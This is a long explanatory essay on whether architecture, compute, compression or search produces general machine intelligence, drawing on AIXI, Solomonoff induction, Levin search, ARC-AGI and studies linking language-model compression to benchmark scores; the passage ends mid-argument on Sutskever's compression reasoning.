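# What produces general machine intelligence: architecture, compute, compression or search?

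## What do architecture, compute, compression and search mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can, including problems nobody prepared it for. For most of its history, AI research produced specialized programs, such as chess programs that could do nothing but play chess. By contrast, a single large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can write software, translate a contract and work on a mathematical proof. Researchers disagree about what made this possible, and about what a machine would still need to be as general as a person.

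Some people credit the architecture, meaning the structure of the model, and others credit compute, the amount of calculation. One old school of thought holds that intelligence is compression, the ability to find short descriptions of data, and another holds that it is search, the ability to go through possibilities until one works. The four differ in kind, because a laboratory buys compute and chooses an architecture, and the machine then uses both to compress and search. The four therefore depend on one another, and much of the disagreement is about how they do so.

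### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large formula. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them, according to the survey *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025).

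The parameters start out random. During pretraining, the training program feeds the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2, the penalty for that token is one bit. The penalty is two bits at 1/4 and ten bits at 1/1024. The loss is the average penalty over many tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions.

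Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, which does not by itself make it reliable at solving problems. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a verifier (such as a unit test or proof checker) scores them, and training makes the choices that led to successful attempts more likely.

All of this uses training compute, which researchers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer each question. It can vary greatly between questions. A model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning before it answers uses roughly a hundred times as much compute as one that writes a hundred tokens.

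### The four factors, and data

Architecture is the fixed structure that determines how information flows through a model and what it learns easily. Today's language models are transformers, in which each position in the text can draw directly on every earlier one. The older LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, so a name on page one is available on page ten only if the summary still contains it. In a chess program, architecture is the form of the function that evaluates positions, which can be a hand-written sum of terms for material and king safety or a neural network. Cognitive design is a narrower term for structure that people build in because they think intelligence needs it, such as a separate module for memory or planning. Transformers have little of it.

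Compute is the number of operations a system performs. For a language model, this includes the operations done once in training and those done each time the model is used. A classical chess program needs almost no training and does nearly all its calculating when it is its turn to move, so a machine twice as fast can examine about twice as many positions in the same time.

Compression means replacing long data with a short description that reproduces it. The limiting case is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a tiny loop can print it. A language model's loss measures compression because a suitable coding scheme can store a text in about as many bits as the model's total loss on it, not counting the size of the model. In chess, a table could list the outcome of every position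 with a king and pawn against a lone king. A handful of rules about where the kings stand relative to the pawn would reproduce most of that table in a fraction of the space.

Search means generating candidates and checking them. A chess program tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to the reply. If there are 30 moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead means checking 810,000 sequences, and looking six ahead means checking 729 million, so chess programs also need a way to judge which lines to drop. A language model searches when it writes a hundred versions of a program, runs the tests on each and returns one that passes.

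"Search" is a more useful term when it means explicitly trying out candidates. Bennett uses it this way when he contrasts search with approximation, which is fitting parameters to data. A broader definition could cover everything, since Bennett points out that any problem is in theory a search problem. Training can also be seen as a search through parameter settings. Bennett gives AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a clear example of a hybrid. Its neural networks estimated which moves were promising and who was winning, and a search used those estimates to explore sequences of moves.

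The usual list of architecture, compute, compression and search mistakenly leaves out data. For a language model, data means the pretraining text, plus the problems and verifiers used in reinforcement learning. For a chess program, it means recorded games by masters, or games the program plays against itself. According to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, better data may account for most of what researchers had been calling algorithmic progress. Developers improve data partly by collecting more of it, but they now also filter text heavily and write or generate material for the tasks they care about.

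### Two definitions of general intelligence

How much each factor seems to matter depends partly on how one defines general intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything a computer could simulate that responds to actions with observations and rewards, from a coin-guessing game to chess. There are infinitely many environments, so an agent's scores can't be averaged with equal weights. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. Every extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, so one that takes 20 more bits to describe gets about a millionth of the weight. They reason that when several hypotheses fit the observations, an intelligent agent should bet on the simplest (Occam's razor), and that a good measure should, on average, reward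 agents for doing so.

On this scale Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, rates very low, below even a trivial program that tabulates which actions led to reward after which observations. The trivial program picks up some regularity in almost every environment, while Deep Blue only plays chess. The scale ignores how much compute an agent uses. Legg and Hutter considered limiting resources but thought a limit was either superfluous or wrong as part of a definition, because nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. The scale does take into account how quickly an agent learns from data, since a slow learner misses rewards along the way.

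This measure is computable only in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build, as Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly capable machines, but Bennett cites a result that a suitable choice of language can make any agent score as optimal. This last objection seems the most damaging, at least for anyone who wants to rank real systems.

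In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, on tasks that require it to generalise. Skill alone proves little, because developers can produce it by hard-coding knowledge, as in Deep Blue, or by supplying huge amounts of data. A lookup table could store a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and meet any new situation with the response to the nearest stored one. With unlimited data it could play the game superbly, but it would be useless at anything else. Chollet's real-life example was OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which beat top players after 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

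Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about simplicity. Suppose a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule is "true above zero". If a third point, −0.1, is then labelled true, the short rule fails, but a program that had kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. In Chollet's view, preparing for an uncertain future requires storing more information, and the most compressed account of the past may have discarded something needed later. An example with three points hardly refutes Occam's razor, but it shows how the two definitions differ on compression.

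The two definitions also differ on data and design. Legg and Hutter's does not penalize built-in knowledge that helps in many environments. Chollet's divides by both built-in knowledge and experience, so a machine that needs much of the internet to learn what a child picks up from a few examples is not very intelligent, whatever it can do. The definitions are closer on compute. Neither, as written, penalizes brute-force search, although *On the Measure of Intelligence* lists computational efficiency as an optional refinement.

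### What the ARC-AGI puzzles test

Chollet turned his definition into a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, with every cell correct. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a diagonal line that rebounds off an obstacle. The puzzles use no language and require only knowledge that is innate according to one theory in developmental psychology: that objects persist, that agents have goals, and the basics of small numbers and geometry. Every puzzle is unique, and the organisers keep some secret so that nobody can practise on them.

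Search still solved many of the puzzles. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the secret puzzles, but *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search through small programs. Version 2 keeps the format but makes such search harder, because several rules interact in one puzzle or each step depends on the result of the step before. Ordinary people can still solve the puzzles, since at least two members of the public solved each one that the designers kept.

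*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. It believes that such dense training, intended or not, has reduced the need to adapt to anything new.

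Version 3 replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level is calculated by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the system's number and squaring the result, so a system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. Blind trial and error in the game therefore lowers the score sharply. Reasoning inside the model does not count as an action, so a system can search through imagined moves before making a real one without lowering its score.

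ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* deals with that separately by plotting cost per task against performance. This is necessary because systems with similar accuracy on these puzzles can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Models can now score well on version 3 too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for that model in September 2026.

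It is less clear what a high score means outside the puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had yet established whether success on the test predicts success at anything else.

### Effective compute, and the trouble with shares

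Comparing a better method with a bigger computer requires a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If the old method needs 4 × 10^21 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10^21, the gain is 4. Effective compute is the actual training compute times the gain, so a run of 10^21 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

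A model's training compute can understate the compute needed to produce it. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of BERT's training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to come first, so the apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold is overstated.

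If a laboratory uses ten times as much compute and also adopts the method with a gain of 4, its effective compute grows fortyfold. The share of that growth due to compute depends on which change is counted first. Suppose effective compute starts at 1 and rises to 40, an increase of 39. If the extra compute is counted first, it adds 9 and the method then adds 30. If the method is counted first, it adds 3 and the extra compute then adds 36. Compute therefore accounts for either 23% or 92% of the increase, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either order.

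Analysts often take logarithms so that the shares don't depend on which change comes first. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of ten is 62% of the way to a factor of forty, and a factor of four is the other 38%. This convention is respectable, but it works only if the gain stays at 4 for every amount of compute. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. Between an LSTM at the lower figure and a transformer at the higher one, the architecture accounts for 28% of the logarithmic growth if the switch comes before the increase in compute and 49% if it comes after.

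An experiment can answer a question about one factor if everything else is held fixed. For example, it can show how far the loss falls when a transformer replaces an LSTM with the same data and 10^21 FLOP, whether more compute would let the LSTM catch up and how much it would need, or how many more problems a given model solves if allowed a hundred attempts. Each answer is established only for the values at which the other factors were held, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others, just as adding one unit of width to a rectangle adds four units of area if it is four units high but only one if it is one unit high.

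## Would brute-force search be enough if compute were unlimited?

If compute were unlimited, a machine would need very little design. Some program produces any intelligent behaviour a computer is capable of, so a machine could find that program by trying programs until one worked, and nobody would have to understand how it worked. Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s and Marcus Hutter from 2000 turned this idea into an exact theory of general intelligence. Nobody can build the agent it describes, but the theory shows how much compute a good design saves and which decisions people would still have to make if compute were unlimited.

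### Kolmogorov complexity

The theory measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which in symbols is:

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x and the program p are strings of zeros and ones, and l(p) is the length of p in bits. U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. U(p) = x means U prints x and stops when it runs p, and "min" picks out the shortest such program.

A different U would give different lengths, because a task that takes one instruction in one programming language may take fifty in another. But Legg and Hutter explain that any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to the shortest program. A 1,000-bit translator is negligible if a string's shortest program has a billion bits, but large if it has only fifty.

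Most long strings have no short program that produces them, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. A bound in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) implies that at most about one string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. So if a short program reproduces a long run of data, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

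### Solomonoff induction

Suppose a sequence begins 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious next number is 10. However, Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and that its next value is 58. Solomonoff's method keeps both rules, along with every other program that fits, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

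M(x) is the total weight of the programs that agree with x, the data so far. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. If the program for "2k" is 20 bits shorter than the program for the long formula, it has about a million times the weight, so 10 is much more likely than 58. If the next number is 58, the short program is ruled out and the long one's share of the remaining weight grows.

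The method learns quickly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that on any deterministic sequence a computer can generate, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. The total is therefore finite even if the sequence never ends.

### AIXI

Solomonoff's method only predicts. AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, also acts. Its programs are possible worlds, each of which takes in the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward after each one. AIXI keeps every program that reproduces its whole history, considers every possible course of events up to some horizon, and takes the first action of the best plan. With a horizon of two steps, the rule is:

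best action = argmax over a₁ of Σ over e₁ of max over a₂ of Σ over e₂ of (r₁ + r₂) × w

w = Σ 2^(−l(q)), over all programs q that fit the history and answer a₁ and a₂ with e₁ and e₂

The a's are actions, and each e is the observation and reward r that the agent receives in return. The sums run over everything that might happen, and w gives more weight to events that short programs produce. The "max" appears because the agent will choose its second action after seeing the result of the first. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest score rather than the score itself. A longer horizon adds more pairs of "max" and "Σ".

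Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to show why an agent needs a planning horizon longer than one step. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the following turn earns several times as much as two turns of rest. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, while AIXI will climb once the programs that describe the slide correctly have most of the weight.

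The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence uses the same kind of weighting:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all environments μ in E

π is the agent and μ is an environment. E is the set of environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. AIXI is the agent with the highest Υ, provided that both use the same U. So on this account the most intelligent possible agent consists of a list of all programs, a rule for weighting them and an exhaustive look-ahead. It has no module for memory, language or physical objects.

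### Why no computer can run AIXI

To find K(x), one could run every program shorter than the best one known and see whether any of them prints x. Some of these programs will run for a very long time before stopping, and others will never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which are which, so a program that has run for a century without printing anything might still print x.

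*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a version of Solomonoff's weighting is "limit computable". This means that an ordinary computer can produce a series of estimates that converges on the right answer, although nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI is not limit computable. AIXI must pick the best action even when the runner-up is worse by an immeasurably small amount, so the estimate of which action is best may switch between the two forever. An agent that only has to come within some fixed margin of the best is limit computable.

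"Unlimited compute" can therefore mean either a finite amount of any size or a computation with no deadline. No finite amount is enough for AIXI itself. A computer with no deadline could get as close as one likes to AIXI's expected reward, but its owner could never know when it had done so.

### Levin search, and what a good design is worth

In 1973, Leonid Levin found a search method that finishes on solvable problems whose answers a verifier can check. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, introduces the method with an example of two algorithms. If you don't know which is faster, you can alternate between their steps until one produces a correct answer, which takes at most about twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search does this with all programs, giving each program of length l a fraction 2^(−l) of the time. The programs are coded so that these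 fractions add up to at most 1. If a program prints a wrong answer, the verifier rejects it and the search continues.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes how to run the search in rounds on a real computer. Each round has a budget of T steps, and a program of length l runs for at most T × 2^(−l) of them. If no program succeeds, T doubles and the next round begins. This cut-off keeps programs that never stop from stalling the search. A program of length l that needs t steps will finish once T reaches 2^l × t, and all the earlier rounds together take no more steps than the last one. The search therefore takes about 2^l × t steps, to within a small factor.

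Suppose the shortest program that solves a problem is 40 bits long and runs for a million steps. Since 2^40 is about 10^12, the search takes about 10^18 steps, or about 35 years on a machine that does a billion steps a second.

A designer who knows something about the problem can use that knowledge to guide the search. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Levin search can use any probability P(p) in place of 2^(−l), and the number of steps becomes t / P(p). If the designer's inductive bias makes the right program 2^20 times more probable, the search takes about 10^12 steps, which is 17 minutes. Those 20 bits of correct information shorten the search as much as a millionfold increase in compute would. But probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so making some programs more probable makes others less probable. If the designer is wrong and the right program becomes 2^20 times less probable,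 the search takes over 30 million years.

Levin search is optimal in a technical sense, because the factor 2^l, where l is the program's length in bits, stays the same however large the problem instance gets. But that factor makes it useless for all but tiny programs. Even five characters of text take forty bits, which makes the factor about a trillion. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art image classifier whose code takes up 280 characters in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. At eight bits per character, 2^l for this program is about 10^674, and checking each candidate would mean training a network. The code is this short only because people spent years engineering PyTorch into a language in which good designs are short.

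Machines can also learn a bias. *The New AI* describes a version of Levin search that raises the probability of each program that solves a problem and lowers the probability of its rivals. Suppose the 40-bit program consists of four subroutines of 10 bits each. Finding one of these on its own takes only about a thousand times its running time. If the system has found all four by solving easier problems, and keeps them in a library of 32 subroutines, it can refer to each in five bits, so the whole program takes 20 bits. The easier problems have supplied the knowledge that the designer needed in the earlier example, so a design that saves exponentially much compute need not come from a person.

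### The choice of universal machine

Solomonoff induction still works well with a badly chosen universal machine U, because a different machine adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any policy, such as always turning left, they construct a "dogmatic prior" by choosing a universal machine that gives a very large weight to one particular world. This world looks normal as long as the agent turns left, but gives no reward ever again after any other action. AIXI will then keep turning left as long as it expects more than some small reward for doing so. It never finds out that the punishment is imaginary, because only a different action could reveal that. In a game of predicting bits, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

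The bias can be small. If the threshold for "some small reward" is a thousandth of the maximum, the bad machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with a translator of only ten bits. A ten-bit bias causes a predictor to make a few extra mistakes, but an agent can get stuck permanently because its choices determine what data it sees. The same construction supports the earlier objection to the Legg-Hutter measure, since on a suitable machine even an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a prior under which AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, never acts at all.

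These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. It would be hard to build a hell into a programming language by accident, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Extra exploration helps, for example through Thompson sampling, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions as a remedy. The agent picks one possible world at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and acts for a while as if that world were real. But somebody has to decide how much exploration is worthwhile, and more compute would not settle that. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that eventually does well on average whatever the machine, but it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

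### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) looks like a more general objection. Suppose a learner must answer yes or no for three cases it has never seen. There are eight possible sets of correct answers, and whatever the learner predicts, it gets an average of 1.5 cases right across the eight. The same reasoning applies to any number of cases and any training data, so if all possible labellings are equally likely, every learner scores 50% on unseen examples on average, however much compute it has. Solomonoff induction does better only in worlds that favour short programs, so its 2^(−l) weighting is itself an inductive bias.

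Goldblum and colleagues dispute the conclusion, drawn by some researchers, that each kind of problem needs its own learner. They argue that nearly all the labellings in Wolpert's average are random noise, whereas real data have structure, much of it common to very different subjects. They turned each row of data tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on the images. Convolutional networks are designed for photographs and assume that neighbouring pixels are related, an assumption that had no basis in these images. The network still performed well, and a mathematical bound based on how far its solution could be compressed accounted for most of its accuracy.

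They also tested language models on number sequences generated by small arithmetic formulas. GPT-3's probability for a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, roughly as in Solomonoff's weighting. Untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters produced repetitive sequences such as 0, 1, 0, 1 far more often than chance would, so part of the preference for simplicity comes from the architecture.

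The reply is evidence against the claim that every problem needs its own design, but it doesn't show that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction. The formulas and repeating patterns in these tests are a tiny fraction of possible programs, and people tend to collect datasets they expect a machine to be able to learn. Goldblum and colleagues also note that a transformer does a bounded amount of computation per input, which rules out many short programs that run for a long time.

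### The lookup table

In theory, a machine could also converse without search or learning. It could look up its replies in a table that lists every possible conversation history and the reply a particular intelligent person would give to each. The machine would then converse exactly like that person. The philosopher Ned Block used such a machine to argue that behaviour alone doesn't make something intelligent.

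The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the table in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He assumes that two people would never exchange more than 10^20 bits before deciding that each other was conscious. The table is then finite, so anyone who believes that no computer could pass as human has to argue from limits on resources such as time and memory. But the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson cites an estimate that no observable process can involve more than about 10^122 bits. At eight bits per character, a table of every possible 51-character string would have more entries than that.

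Any program that holds a long conversation and fits in the universe must therefore be vastly smaller than the table. Several writers before Aaronson had argued that such a program would need to represent concepts and reason, and that this is why intuitions about the table don't carry over to it. Aaronson finds the argument interesting but takes no position on whether compactness makes a program conscious. For general intelligence, it is enough that a machine without compression would need an impossible amount of memory. In a footnote, Aaronson credits Gil Kalai with the possibility that an efficient program exists but would take exponential resources to find. Levin search faces this difficulty, and a learned bias is a way around it.

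### What computable approximations achieved

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built an agent that replaces both of AIXI's impossible parts. It uses a large family of trees in place of all programs. The trees predict each bit from the most recent ones, and simpler trees get more weight. Before each move, the agent samples some possible futures rather than considering all of them. It needed between 250 and 25,000 samples to play near-optimally, depending on the task.

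Running on an eight-core workstation, the agent came close to the best possible score on eight small tasks without being told the rules. It needed 500,000 turns of experience to learn noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, and 5 million to learn a three-card version of poker. In another task, it had to choose between two doors, one hiding a pot of gold and the other a tiger, and could give up some reward to listen for the tiger first. This took 25,000 turns of experience and more than ten seconds of search per move.

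The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent couldn't see the whole maze. Veness and colleagues encoded each turn in 26 bits, so an exhaustive four-turn look-ahead could involve about 2 × 10^31 sequences. With 500 samples per move, the agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score rose with more experience and more search.

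These results show that the theory can lead to a working general learner, but they are poor evidence for brute force. Veness and colleagues chose the trees, and for each task they set how many past bits the agent could use, how far ahead it looked and how often it tried random actions. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, because the trees would need too much experience. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extends the same prediction method so that people can supply background knowledge more easily.

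## Is intelligence a form of compression?

The AIXI approximation that learned Pac-Man predicted its observations with context-tree weighting, an algorithm that information theorists developed to compress files. The algorithm suited both tasks because any good predictor can serve as a good compressor. Some researchers go much further and say that intelligence is compression. They may mean that a system's ability to compress measures its intelligence, that training a system to compress makes it intelligent, or that compression and intelligence are the same thing. Good evidence supports the first claim, at least for language models that have only been pretrained, and some evidence supports the second. The third is harder to defend when compute is limited.

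### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Suppose a weather station sends one report a day: sun with probability 1/2, cloud with probability 1/4, and rain or snow with probability 1/8 each. Numbering the four reports takes two bits a day. If the station instead uses the codewords 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow, it sends an average of 1.75 bits a day. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each report ends.

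Short codewords are scarce. If 0 means sun, no other codeword can start with 0, so that one bit uses up half of all possible strings. A codeword of length l uses up a fraction 2^(−l), and these fractions can't add up to more than 1. Probabilities obey the same limit, and the average length is lowest when each event's fraction equals its probability p:

2^(−l) = p, so l = −log₂ p

An event with probability 1/2 therefore takes one bit, and an event with probability 1/8 takes three. Bad predictions require extra bits. If the four kinds of weather are in fact equally common, the station's variable-length code averages 2.25 bits, compared with 2 bits for plain numbering.

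The probabilities of successive tokens in a text multiply, so the numbers of bits needed to encode them add up. The sum is the language model's total loss on the text. A likely token may need only a fraction of a bit, but a codeword must be at least one bit long. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding the whole message as a single codeword.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) illustrates arithmetic coding with the four letters "AIXI". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities, so A gets 0 to 0.45. It then divides A's interval among the possible second letters, and I gets 0.09 to 0.36. After two more divisions, the width of the remaining interval equals the probability of the whole word. The encoder sends a binary fraction that fits inside this interval, here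 0101010, which covers roughly 0.328 to 0.336. The receiver, which has the same model, repeats the divisions and each time picks the letter whose interval contains that number. The code is at most two bits longer than the model's total loss, however long the message is.

### Does the model count as part of the code?

The receiver can't decode anything without the model, so an honest count may have to include it. The minimum description length principle does so:

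total length = L(model) + L(data, given the model)

The first term, the model's length, prevents a model from "compressing" a file to nothing by memorising it. Memorising saves nothing because the model is then as long as the file. Qin and Zhang (2026) write in *Agentic System as Compressor* that a good description puts reusable regularities in the model and the peculiarities of each sample in the rest of the description.

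Marcus Hutter's compression prize, launched in 2006, applies this principle. Contestants compress the first billion bytes of an old copy of the English Wikipedia, and their score is the combined size of the compressed file and the program that unpacks it. The program must finish within about 50 hours on one processor core, with 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics chip. A new record must be at least 1% smaller than the last, and the winner receives a share of a 500,000-euro fund equal to the percentage improvement. In 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set a record of about 110.8 million bytes, or 11% of the original.

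Large language models can't compete under these rules. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. When Delétang and colleagues included the model's size in the compressed size of a one-gigabyte file, the total was 140 times the size of the original. They also trained small transformers on Wikipedia and found a best model size for each amount of text, beyond which extra parameters took up more space than they saved.

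Prequential coding, another way to measure description length, counts the training script but not the parameters. The receiver starts with the same untrained model as the sender, decodes the first stretch of text, trains the model on it, and uses the improved model to decode the next stretch. The total length is the script plus all the losses the model incurred while learning. A network with billions of parameters can therefore be a short description of its training data, because a short script and the data determine the parameters. This weakens the objection that huge models are the opposite of compression. However, both sides have to do all the training, and someone who wants to store a single file will still prefer a small program.

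### How well language models compress

Delétang and colleagues tested compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The percentages are compressed size relative to original size, excluding the size of the model.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, for any file | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
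| FLAC, for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although its training data was text. According to the paper's abstract, it compressed the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. Its parameters stayed fixed, so it had to pick up the patterns of each image or sound from the 2,048 bytes it saw at a time. The small transformer compressed Wikipedia very well but more than doubled the size of images and speech, so learning to compress one kind of data well doesn't produce a general compressor. The generality seems to come from the larger models' size and the variety of their training text, but this experiment doesn't separate the two.

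### Do better compressors score higher on tests?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 language models from many developers on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area they gathered roughly 100 million characters of matching text, such as code from GitHub for the coding tests. They chose recent text so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They measured compression in bits per character because models split text into tokens differently.

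The average test score fell almost in a straight line as the number of bits rose, with a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line. Predictions of a model's score from compression alone were off by about 3 percentage points. Jamba, which combines transformer layers with layers of a different design, was close to the same line for coding. If that holds generally, an architecture affects test scores mainly by changing how well the model predicts.

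Some models departed from the line. Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the fit for mathematics because those models had probably seen the test questions in training. DeepSeek's coding models did better than their compression predicted, possibly because they were trained on data aimed at such tests. Compression of web pages predicted mathematics scores much less well than compression of mathematics papers did, as one would expect if "compression" stands for many separate skills. Getting the final sign wrong in a page of algebra may add only a few bits to a total of thousands, so a low average loss is weak evidence of skill at algebra unless the text contains a lot of it.

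In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested newer coding models and found a curved relationship between compression and coding ability, rather than a linear one. They first compared compression with the scores that developers had reported, and found no clear relationship. They suspected that some models were failing on answer format and that others had been trained on similar questions. So they gave every model the same brief extra training in formatting answers, then tested it on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages.

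Compression then correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. On a logarithmic curve, each saving of a given number of bits multiplies the score by the same factor. If a saving of 0.1 bits per character raised a score from 20 to 30, another 0.1 would raise it to 45. The typical error was 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for a straight line, but the two are hard to compare because the smaller figure appears to be on the logarithmic scale. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier line was one end of the curve. The fit was worse for single tasks, and worse for the database language SQL than for Python.

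In this literature, "compression" sometimes means how tightly a model's internal representations cluster, rather than loss. *Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined a measure of this clustering across 18 models and found a rank correlation of 0.935 with size but only 0.445 with ability. Many nearly empty directions in the representations inflated the measure, and corrected versions had correlations with ability above 0.9. The 0.445 figure is a poor argument against the results on loss, because it is based on clustering.

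Both studies of loss examined models soon after pretraining. Later training for conversation makes a model worse at compressing arbitrary text, and many systems now also use search and tools. Qin and Zhang extend the measure to whole systems by counting the bits of hints a system needs to reproduce an acceptable answer. If the system finds one within 1,024 random attempts, the hint is the number of the successful attempt, which takes ten bits. A component's value is the number of bits it saves. In chess, for example, software that excludes illegal moves shortens the description of the move played. Tools, retrieved documents and similar components all reduced the number of bits in small experiments on five tasks. The measure can detect progress while a system still fails nearly every task, but the credit each component gets depends on the order in which the components are added.

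### Does learning to compress produce ability?

The correlation between compression and test scores doesn't show that one causes the other, because developers who use more compute and better data improve both. In a 2023 talk, *An Observation on Generalization*, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, offered a theoretical reason to expect a causal link. He wanted to explain why unsupervised learning works, where a model trains on data without labelled answers. If a model trains on labelled examples of a task, statistical theory can guarantee good results on similar examples, but there is no equally simple explanation for why predicting web pages should help a model translate.

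Let X be a huge collection of ordinary text and Y the data for the task, and let C be the length to which a compressor can reduce them. A good compressor satisfies:

C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y), give or take a small constant

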